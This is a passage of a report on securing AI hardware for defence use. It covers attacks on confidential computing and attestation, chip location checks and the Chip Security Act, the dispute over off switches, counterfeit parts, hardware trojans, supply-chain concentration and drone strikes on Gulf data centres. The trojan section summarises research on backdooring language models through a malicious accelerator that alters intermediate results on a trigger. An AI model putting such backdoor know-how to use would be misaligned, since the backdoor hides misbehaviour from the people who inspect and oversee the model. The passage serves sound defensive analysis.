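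A captured drone is worse still, because the opponent has unlimited time to work on it unobserved. Drones rarely carry Intel or AMD server processors, so the 2025 attacks do not transfer directly, but the underlying difficulty remains. If the drone has to work without a radio link, the key that decrypts its model must be on board. If it gets the key by radio after attestation, an opponent who can forge the attestation might obtain the key too, unless the drone's owner has noticed the loss and blocked that drone.

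### New attacks and partial fixes in 2026

Encrypting the same data differently each time would stop an attacker from building a dictionary. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did this, but for at most 512 megabytes of memory. Server chips must protect up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption in its existing processors. Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

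Intel recommends an integrity mode on its recent processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but it would not necessarily stop *DDRop*, a newer attack from September 2026 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The team built an interposer that makes chosen writes to DDR5 memory disappear. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly and would pass an integrity check if its old tag also survived. On Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, the team switched a protected machine into debug mode and forged its attestation reports.

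Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were bulky and slowed it down, which an alert operator might have noticed. The DDRop interposer runs at full speed, and an attacker can fit it in minutes. Like TEE.fail, the attack also requires control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Several other attacks of 2026 need no physical access, so the companies cannot dismiss them as out of scope. All those below affect AMD processors:

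- Fabricked redirects traffic inside the processor so that a malicious host can read protected memory and forge reports. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.
- *Mior* (2026) exploits the same internal network in a different way, with similar results.
- *SKYFALL* recovers fragments of protected data from the processor's cache.
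- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret from which an older AMD server chip, code-named Milan, derives its attestation keys.

The Milan result is probably the most serious in the long term. AMD can patch the vulnerability with new firmware, but it cannot replace a secret that is fixed in the chip and an attacker may already have copied. An agency that rents Milan servers or buys them used has no simple way to know whether their secrets have been copied.

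Attestation can also fail without any fault in the chip. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a customer's connection from the server that had passed attestation to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

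The most practical response so far is to check who holds the machine. In Sakurai's system, an organisation reads each processor's unique identity number and signs a certificate for it. The customer then accepts a server only if the number in its attestation report matches one of the organisation's certificates. A forged report from a hobbyist's machine fails because it has the wrong number. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud companies. Members of a group called Proof of Cloud confirm in person where a machine is, which costs more but requires less trust in the owner.

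These certificates still depend on trust in people. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and a stolen server would keep a valid certificate until someone noticed the theft and revoked it. The scheme therefore works well for an agency that wants to be sure it is connected to its own guarded site, but does little for one that doubts the site's owner.

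### Seals, sensors and erased keys

Banks and governments have long used hardware security modules, small devices that store keys and are built for hostile surroundings. They have two kinds of physical defence. Tamper evidence, such as a seal or a brittle coating, shows afterwards that someone has opened the device. Tamper response acts at once, usually by erasing the keys. The US standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels:

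| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases exposed keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Sensors on every side that erase keys on any break-in, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

An interposer attack on a level 2 machine would succeed but break the seal, which helps only if someone checks the seal before trusting the machine again. Level 3 or 4 would be much better for a drone, because nobody will be there to check the seal.

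There is no well-known example of a complete AI server with a level 3 or 4 certificate, because such a server is hard to both cool and seal. A typical security module is a card that uses tens of watts, while a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, all of which leaves as heat. Air cooling needs large openings, through which someone could insert a probe. Water cooling may help, since two pipes can carry out most of the heat, but the enclosure would still need sealed passages for power and network cables.

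Temperature and voltage sensors are also less useful for detecting tampering in an AI server than in a security module. In a security module, an unusual temperature or voltage is a good sign of an attack, but in an AI server both change constantly with the workload. Limits wide enough to avoid false alarms could let an attacker tamper with the server undetected.

False alarms can disable equipment when the response is to erase keys. If a sensor wrongly erased a drone's keys on one flight in 200, a force flying 1,000 missions a day would lose the AI on five aircraft daily without any enemy action. Repairs at ground sites can also trigger erasure, because replacing a failed memory module means opening the enclosure. The site would need a safe copy of the keys elsewhere and staff with the authority to reload them.

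A cheaper option is to put only the keys in a certified module. This protects the model while the machine is off, because the storage stays encrypted. But once the module has released the key, the weights are in the GPU's memory and erasing the key no longer protects them, so the tamper response should also cut the power. Ordinary memory then loses its contents, usually within seconds or minutes, though an opponent who chills it quickly may have more time to read it.

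### Chips that report where they are

American export rules bar the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but officials have few ways to know where a chip goes after its first sale. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports location checks, cites a Financial Times estimate that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that, days before a House committee took up the bill, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

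The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton's 2025 version would give exporters 180 days to add location checks to advanced chips and require them to report diversion or tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a slower and looser version on 26 March 2026. *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from the office of the sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reports a voice vote.

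The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and lets it choose what counts as one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chip itself. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reasonably objects that the "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

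The Chip Security Act has since become part of the annual defence bill, which still needs final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the act needed, agreed on 3 December. Negotiators released the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December.

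The strictest kind of check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

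Industry and the act's supporters disagree about whether this is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA staff had privately agreed they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. Because the timing method is simple, the industry's objection is more convincing about cost and upkeep than about basic feasibility.

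The tampering evidence is a stronger objection. An owner who copies a chip's secret key to a computer in Singapore could make the chip appear to be there. None of the 2025 attacks extracted such a key from an NVIDIA GPU; TEE.fail borrowed a genuine report instead. But the Milan result shows that software alone can extract a secret fixed in a processor, and a smuggler can work on a chip for years. The cost of labour would also do little to deter smugglers. At an assumed $30,000 each, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips. If defeating the check took a technician an hour per chip, the whole shipment would take about 17 years of one person's work, which would cost little compared with the chips.

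A smuggler could also disconnect the chips, so a chip that stops responding would be a warning sign, although many secure sites disconnect theirs for legitimate reasons. If a million chips were abroad and 2% stopped responding because of faults, scrapping or network changes, investigators would have 20,000 innocent cases mixed in with the smuggled ones. That list would still be far better than the one they have now, so location checks are worth having as a source of leads if the Commerce Department has enough inspectors to follow them up. The checks cannot reveal who is using a chip remotely.

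The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that the checks would also help exporters, because officials could approve more sales if they could see where the chips went. This is plausible for buyers in friendly countries, but less so for buyers who suspect that the checks do more than they are supposed to.

### The dispute over an off switch

A location check does not disable a smuggled chip. An off switch would make the chip useless to a smuggler or to an army that captured an allied data centre. In one design, the chip would stop working when it received a signed command. In another, it would stop unless it regularly received a new licence, so it would shut down even if a thief disconnected it from the network. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires verification but does not call for either kind of off switch.

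NVIDIA opposes any such switch. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states would try to use. His example was the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 with built-in access for investigators, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Reber also rejected the comparison with remote locking on phones, because a phone's owner chooses and controls that feature.

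NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position. Reber was writing days after China's internet regulator questioned the company about its H20 chip. A buyer in China cannot easily settle the matter by inspecting the chip, because most of the relevant firmware is closed, as Gu and colleagues found. Even a function that only reports location may look to that buyer like a step toward an off switch. The H20 episode shows that a proposal in Congress to track chips can damage trust in them before anyone builds the feature.

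The tampering evidence supports NVIDIA's technical argument fairly well. Within about a year, researchers extracted attestation keys or secrets from processors made by Intel and AMD, which both have long experience protecting them. An attacker with a stolen location key can fake the location of one chip, but a stolen master key for an off switch could be used to stop every chip that accepts it, which would be a common-cause failure.

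One weakness in NVIDIA's argument is that the company already signs the firmware its chips accept. Someone who stole its signing key, or a government that could compel the company, might be able to disable chips with a false update. Not having a dedicated switch reduces the danger but does not remove it. An isolated site that tests updates before installing them is better protected than one that accepts them automatically.

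NSPM-11 requires that no company or adversary be able to disable military AI, which makes an off switch very hard to justify in any chip that American forces use. Restricting the switch to exported chips would avoid the conflict in principle, but the armed forces buy mostly commercial chips. The manufacturer would therefore have to make a separate military version or permanently remove the function, and the Pentagon would have to verify the removal. Licences that expire would be especially dangerous, because a unit whose communications the enemy had cut could not renew them and would lose its AI.

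Location checks fit the rule more easily, since a chip that only responds to a timing signal keeps working if the signal stops. But they could still reveal a secret site. The act applies to chips sent abroad, which might include those at American bases, so the Commerce Department should explicitly exempt chips at those bases.

For military equipment, a switch that only the owner holds avoids most of these problems. A drone can erase its own keys when someone opens it or when its crew orders it to, which keeps the model from an enemy without giving any outsider control of the drone. This arrangement can't enforce export rules, because the smuggler would hold the switch.

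## Counterfeit parts, hidden alterations and dependence on few factories

Guards, seals and signed firmware protect a server after it arrives. By then its parts have passed through many companies in several countries, and one of those companies may have supplied a worn chip or secretly changed a circuit. The parts may also never arrive.

### From design to delivery

For a server built around NVIDIA accelerators, NVIDIA designs the processor and sends the layout to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes the processor and joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a memory maker. Contract manufacturers then mount the finished package on a board and build the server, which may pass through several dealers before it reaches the buyer.

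| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers combine their own circuits with blocks licensed from other firms | A licensed block contains a malicious circuit |
| Manufacture | A factory turns the layout into silicon | Someone alters the layout, or the factory stops |
| Memory | A memory maker stacks and tests HBM | Shortage, or rejected memory sold as good |
| Packaging | A plant joins the processor and memory | Shortage |
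| Assembly | A contractor adds power parts, network cards and a management controller | Recycled small parts, or an extra component on the board |
| Shipping and resale | Carriers and dealers move the server | Someone swaps parts, or a blockade stops delivery |

Buyers usually see only the last of these steps. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a Pentagon estimate that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods. The main federal purchasing database gives little information about where those goods come from. GAO recommended that the Pentagon examine the benefits and difficulties of asking contractors for the country of origin. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO reported that it was still working on this in January 2026.

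The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data-centre developers to find out where important equipment and its firmware are designed, made, assembled, programmed, updated and serviced. This is sensible because a power controller assembled in Texas might still get its updates from an office in another country. But developers can only ask the suppliers they know about.

### Counterfeits in military equipment

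Most counterfeit chips are real chips rather than copies. Typically, a dealer takes old chips off scrapped circuit boards, sands off the markings and prints new ones. Such a chip may pass a quick test, then fail early because of its previous use. A factory can also make more chips than the customer ordered. In Semiconductor Engineering, Scott Best of Rambus, which sells chip security technology, gives the example of a factory that receives an order for 10 million chips, makes 11 million and sells the extra million itself. Best adds that the most advanced chips are too complex to clone, so people who seek them illegally rely on overproduction and reuse.

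The largest public count of counterfeits in American weapons comes from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which in 2012 reported about 1,800 cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million suspect parts. The same year, GAO set up a fictitious company to test the market and bought military-grade parts online. None of the 16 parts it received was legitimate, according to GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). Twelve were suspected counterfeits of real products, and four had part numbers that GAO had invented. The test shows that some vendors would supply parts that didn't exist, but it doesn't measure how common fakes were, because GAO deliberately asked for rare, impossible and non-existent parts.

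The Pentagon began requiring its agencies to report suspect parts in 2013 and its contractors in 2014, according to GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016). The shared database received 526 reports in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, with fewer in the later years. Agencies and contractors attributed the decline partly to better buying practices. Weak reporting would produce the same decline, so we can't tell from the figures whether the problem shrank.

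In the best-documented recent case, Onur Aksoy, who ran dozens of companies in the United States, sold fake Cisco network devices that came from China and Hong Kong. Many were older or discarded models that counterfeiters had altered to look like new, more expensive ones. US customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, according to Manufacturing Business Technology. A court sentenced Aksoy to 78 months in prison in 2024, and he agreed to pay Cisco $100 million. Prosecutors put total sales at hundreds of millions of dollars, the GSA Office of Inspector General reported.

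Investigators found the devices in classified information systems and in platforms supporting the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and the B-52 bomber, according to the Justice Department. Many failed, and some failures cost users tens of thousands of dollars. The public account describes fraud and malfunction but doesn't mention spying. The case is still alarming because anyone who could sell a worn-out switch into a classified network could probably have sold one with malicious firmware.

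Graphics cards are also faked, though the known cases involve less money and target consumers. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) relays a Chinese dealer's account of buying a card with missing memory and plastic in place of the processor. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that a Russian repair specialist found a more realistic fake processor. A buyer would discover such a fake when the card failed to start, but a worn data-centre card with a false history is harder to spot because it works on arrival.

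No public audit or prosecution appears to describe a counterfeit AI accelerator in a military system, but the illicit trade in genuine ones is large. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that a sham property company helped ship 400 NVIDIA A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. It also reports an alleged $2.5 billion scheme by Supermicro's co-founder. If some of those chips return to the open market, nobody will be able to say with confidence how they were used or who handled them.

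Under Pentagon purchasing rules meant to keep out counterfeits, a contractor should buy parts from the original manufacturer or its authorised dealers while they are available, and must take responsibility for checking parts from any other source. The section of the 2026 defence act on AI security also covers counterfeits. The purchasing rules work well for new accelerators, which manufacturers and authorised dealers still sell, but are harder to follow for old weapons. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) cites an estimate that more than half of the parts for keeping Air Force equipment in service came from the grey market, meaning dealers the manufacturer has not authorised. AI servers bought today could face the same problem if they stay in service after production stops.

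### How a hidden circuit works

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger activates the payload when a rare event occurs, such as a particular sequence of numbers. The payload then leaks a secret, shuts the chip down or changes a result. Until the event occurs, the chip behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the trojan.

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) applies the idea to language models. In its scenario, a customer hires a dishonest supplier to build a custom accelerator for its model. The supplier adds logic that observes some of the model's intermediate results and changes them when a chosen condition occurs. The model file could pass every inspection on trusted hardware and still misbehave on the supplier's chip. This supplier knows the model in advance, but someone altering a general-purpose GPU would have to design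 the trojan years before knowing which model will run on it. That makes a targeted change to the model's answers much harder. A trojan that leaks keys or stops the chip would not require knowing the model.

The alteration can be tiny. Designers build chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) designed a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor, by replacing just two cells. They swapped two inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0, for buffers, which pass the signal on unchanged. The circuit that checks whether a program may perform a privileged operation then approved every such operation, so any program could have read the processor's most protected memory.

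Dorschel and colleagues simulated the design but never manufactured it. Their trojan also has no trigger, so it would be exposed the first time a program succeeded in doing something forbidden. A stealthier version would need many more cells.

### What inspection finds

The most direct way to look for a trojan is to photograph the chip and compare it with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* in 2023. One team secretly made ten changes to each chip's design file, which creates the same mismatch as changing the chip. The other team ground and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the cells with an electron microscope and used software to search for differences. The chip generations in the table run from 90 nanometres, the oldest, to 28 nanometres, the newest.

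| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 of about 3.4 million cells, or 0.015%. Only one flagged cell in 15 was a real change, because real changes were rare. A person can check a few hundred images, so this is a good result for chips of that size.

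But the first team picked cells at random, while a real attacker would pick cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images with a better method, which compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections called vias, and caught all 40 changes. They also found that the 28-nanometre library contains five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns, including the inverter and buffer in their trojan. Better photographs of this kind would not distinguish the cells in these pairs. Imaging that shows how the silicon was chemically treated might, but it costs much more.

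As a remedy, a designer can tell the design software to avoid the nine cell types in those five pairs, so an attacker has no lookalike to exploit. On the 28-nanometre processor, this added only 0.013% to the chip's area and 0.022% to its power use. Because the change has to be made by the designer, an agency that buys finished GPUs has to ask the manufacturer for it.

Scaling the inspection up to an AI accelerator is a bigger obstacle. The photographed part of the 28-nanometre chip covered just under one square millimetre, while NVIDIA's H100 covers 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the H100's smaller features would probably slow it further. On a chip with a billion cells, the software would wrongly flag about 245,000 at the same rate of false alarms. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common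 as chip features shrink, though their evidence comes from only one 28-nanometre library.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so the buyer can't use any chip it has checked. This matters less if the attacker changed the factory's master pattern, because every chip then carries the trojan and one sample is enough. If someone swapped 1% of the chips during shipping, the buyer would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a swapped one.

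Electrical tests leave the chip intact. A chip's power use depends on the calculations it performs, so extra activity can show up in its power trace. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) trained a program on normal traces from a microcontroller, a small chip like those that manage a drone's motors or battery. The program caught 93.2% of traces from a tampered version, with false alarms on 1% of normal ones. The study tested only tampered firmware on a single physical chip, so the result shows little about altered silicon or how well the test would work given normal variation between chips.

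The program's detection rate varied with the kind of tampering. It detected almost all the traces with an added delay but only 53% of those with a one-bit change to the output. It detected none with a hidden command, because the test never used that command. For the same reason, a power test is unlikely to find a trojan that stays completely inactive until triggered.

If the test's 93.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate held for every part, and one part in 10,000 had been altered, screening 100,000 parts would catch about nine of the ten altered ones and flag about 1,000 good ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged parts would be altered. The test would still be useful for deciding which parts to examine under a microscope, as Thummala and colleagues propose.

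Before a chip is manufactured, software can search the circuit for parts that never switch on during testing, or trace whether a secret can reach an output. The designer can also fill empty space on the chip to leave an attacker nowhere to add circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts at the 7-nanometre generation against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. Design checks also require the design files, which a company like NVIDIA has little reason to give to a customer.

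### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to server motherboards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American company. Citing 17 unnamed sources, the article said that the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips gave attackers access through the servers' management controllers.

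Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired examined current and older boards and found no malicious hardware, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

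That last fact is strong evidence against the story, because a physical implant can be photographed, X-rayed and passed to another laboratory. With so many alleged victims, at least one example should have surfaced by now. Secret evidence may exist, but outsiders cannot assess it. The method itself is credible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins added a chip costing about $2 to a Cisco firewall at home and used it to gain administrator access. The dispute is weak evidence that such implants are common, but it is still a reasonable basis for an agency to photograph its boards on arrival and compare them with a trusted example.

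### Where the parts come from

Buyers of the newest accelerators are at least as likely to face a shortage as to receive a bad part, because each main step in making them depends on very few companies.

TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. Common estimates put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90%. TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's, AMD's and Google's accelerators, so an agency that buys from all three still depends mainly on one company's factories.

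Three companies make HBM. Counterpoint Research estimated that in the same quarter SK hynix of South Korea shipped 62% of it, Micron of the United States 21% and Samsung of South Korea 17%. A supplier's nationality is only a rough guide to the risk, because Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, and SK hynix uses TSMC to make the bottom layer of its stacks of HBM4, the memory in NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators.

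The next bottleneck is advanced packaging, which places the processor and memory side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring. TSMC does most of this for AI chips, almost entirely in Taiwan. Estimates of its packaging capacity at the end of 2025 were around 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) calls packaging a bottleneck for American production and wants Congress to extend its subsidies to cover packaging.

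Production of some materials and machines is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company, makes nearly all the insulating film used under large processors. China produced 99% of the world's newly refined gallium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey, and banned its export to the United States from December 2024 until November 2025. Gallium is used mainly in radar and power electronics, so a shortage would directly affect the armed forces but have less effect on AI processors.

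New plants are slowly reducing this dependence. TSMC began large-scale production in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 it and NVIDIA presented the first wafer of Blackwell processors made there. That wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In early 2026, TSMC expected a second, more advanced Arizona plant to start production in the second half of 2027. Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and SK hynix's HBM plant in Indiana are both due in 2028. Intel has started making its most advanced chips in Arizona, and TSMC has a plant in Japan that makes older types. If these plans hold, the United States will be able to carry out every main step in making an AI accelerator at some scale by about 2028, though still with Dutch machines and Japanese materials.

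Brackett also warns against looking only at GPUs. Field-programmable gate arrays, chips that customers can reconfigure after purchase, are common in weapons and use older manufacturing methods, in which China has built very large capacity. The Taiwanese company ASPEED designs most of the world's management controllers, a cheap server part, and a rack of accelerators worth millions of dollars cannot ship without one.

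### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Suppose an agency has 20,000 accelerators and plans to buy 10,000 more each year. Taiwanese output then stops, nobody else can supply the chips, and the agency's existing ones wear out at 0.4% to 0.8% a year, based on rates the University of Illinois recorded.

| Length of halt | Chips not delivered | Chips worn out | Fleet compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
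| One month | 830 | 6–14 | 4% smaller |
| One year | 10,000 | 70–160 | About a third smaller |
| Three years | 30,000 | 220–490 | About 60% smaller |

A one-month halt would hardly affect this agency, provided the factories restart without losing their unfinished chips. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so a factory always holds about three months of unfinished chips. If a sudden power loss ruined them, a one-month halt could eliminate nearly four months of deliveries. Prices would also jump as other customers rushed to buy the remaining chips.

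After a year, the agency still has almost all the machines it started with. It can run its existing models, but it has to give up or postpone a third of the work it had planned. The government could rent or requisition accelerators from American cloud companies, which own far more of them than the armed forces do. Those machines are in ordinary commercial buildings, so moving classified work onto them would take time and carry some risk.

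A three-year halt would become a strategic problem, because the agency would be running old hardware and any rival with its own factories would have had time to catch up. China would also lose Taiwan's output if a war caused the halt, but it makes some AI chips at home. By then, new plants elsewhere would be starting to make up for some of the lost output. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract factories would take at least three years and $350 billion, and that each year without them would cost electronics companies $490 billion. Both dollar figures predate the AI boom and are probably too low now.

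Equipment that armies lose in battle would run short much sooner. A force that loses 2,000 AI-guided drones a month needs 24,000 new processors a year to replace them, and a halt in supply of a month or two could ground some units. Three years of replacement chips for the agency's data centre would fit in a few dozen crates.

### Comparing the remedies

Five remedies are in use or under discussion, and none deals with all three harms.

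| Remedy | Fake parts | Hidden changes | Lost supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited secure factory | Strong for the chips it makes | Strong against outsiders, weaker against staff | Helps if the factory is at home |
| Measuring commercial parts | Strong | Partial | No help |
| Stockpile | Strong if bought from the maker | No help | Good for repairs, poor for growth |
| Second supplier | More sources to check | Lets the buyer compare results | Good if the factories are separate |
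| Home production | Fewer handovers | Partial | Good if it includes memory and packaging |

The Pentagon has accredited trusted factories since the 2000s. The rule discussed at the 2016 National Academies workshop required custom-designed chips for important military systems to come from accredited suppliers. One participant pointed out that the rule did not cover commercial parts, which made up most of the electronics in those systems. That gap is larger for AI, because almost every accelerator is a commercial part.

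Accredited factories also tend to fall behind the leading edge. A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more, which is about $17,000 per wafer if it makes 240,000 wafers a year for five years. The US military buys only a percent or two of the world's chips. If a factory served only military customers and made 1% as many wafers, the cost would be about $1.7 million per wafer. The owner therefore needs commercial customers or keeps old equipment. GlobalFoundries, for years the Pentagon's main trusted manufacturer, stopped developing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 because of the cost. TSMC was making 2-nanometre chips by the end of 2025.

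Bureaucracy adds to the delay. A Pentagon official told the National Academies workshop in 2016 that a new department-wide policy could take two years to write and two more to carry out. Two generations of AI accelerators can come out in that time. Another participant suggested buying factory technology three or four generations old, at a small fraction of its original price. Chips made this way would suit radios and missile controls, but they would run a language model slowly and use far more power.

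At the 2024 workshop, Saverio Fazzari of Booz Allen Hamilton argued that the government should own and operate a leading-edge factory, according to the National Academies. This would give the government the most control, at roughly the cost per wafer calculated above. In 2024 the US government instead awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for it in a protected part of a commercial operation. This looks like the better bargain, since Intel's other customers would help pay for new equipment. Intel would still have to adapt any design made for TSMC's process, which usually takes more than a year.

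Measuring commercial parts is the only option that works for the GPUs agencies are buying now. It combines purchase records, X-rays, electrical tests and destructive inspection of a few samples, and is limited mainly by staff and time. Jeff Krieg of the NSA told the 2024 workshop that other agencies often ask the NSA to assess a wide variety of parts without notice. Sandia National Laboratories, which needs guaranteed security for nuclear weapons work, designs and tests its own hardware instead, but only for fairly simple systems.

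Stockpiling makes sense for repairs. At an assumed $30,000 each, 500 spare accelerators would cost the hypothetical agency $15 million and cover three years of wear. Buying all 30,000 chips in its three-year plan in advance would cost $900 million, and many would be out of date before they were used. A stockpile should also include cheap parts, such as management controllers and power supplies, because lacking any one of them can keep a server out of service.

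A second supplier helps only if its chips come from a different factory, with different memory and packaging plants. Few such suppliers exist today. Several speakers at the 2016 workshop raised the separate idea of splitting the manufacture of one chip between two factories. One plant makes the transistors and another adds the wiring, so staff at the first plant never have the whole design and would struggle to insert a useful trojan. But the chip then depends on both plants, and a halt at either stops production.

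Domestic production shortens the shipping route and puts the factory under domestic law. It also makes a foreign blockade much less damaging once packaging and memory production are domestic too. An insider could still carry out the cell-swapping attack, which needs only one person with access to the layout files, and that person could work in Arizona as easily as in Taiwan. The attacker might also break into the factory's file storage from abroad. Dorschel and colleagues recommend signing the layout before it goes to the factory, restricting who can open it and logging every change. These controls cost little compared with a new factory, and a chip designer can request them from a factory in any country.

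## Strikes, fires and outages at data centres

Trusted chips and spare parts are useful only in a working data centre. A missile, a fire or a faulty update can stop every machine in a data centre at once, and sometimes the backup machines too. The public evidence consists of individual cases, and the most important is Iran's 2026 campaign against Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

### The strikes in the Gulf

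Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from one another. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that a region's zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other. They are close enough to exchange data in about a millisecond, and a fire or local power cut is unlikely to affect more than one. But a country with long-range drones can reach all of them, and the guards, fences and cameras at each site only keep out intruders.

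The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 2 March AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone struck near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and in some places firefighting caused water damage. Water can ruin servers that an explosion didn't damage. Fire risk also delayed the return of power. An early AWS notice, quoted by Tom's Hardware, mentions permission to restore it safely. Backup generators don't solve that problem, because electricity from any source could restart a fire in damaged equipment.

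TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at the same time, so standard plans for switching between zones failed. Part of the difficulty is capacity. Three zones that share the work equally can survive the loss of one if each runs at no more than two thirds of its capacity, but to survive the loss of two, each must run at no more than one third. Few operators would leave two thirds of their accelerators idle.

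AWS confirmed a second disruption in Bahrain in late March and linked it to nearby drones, but did not confirm whether they had hit its buildings, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). A second zone failed in April, taking AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iran attacked again with cruise missiles.

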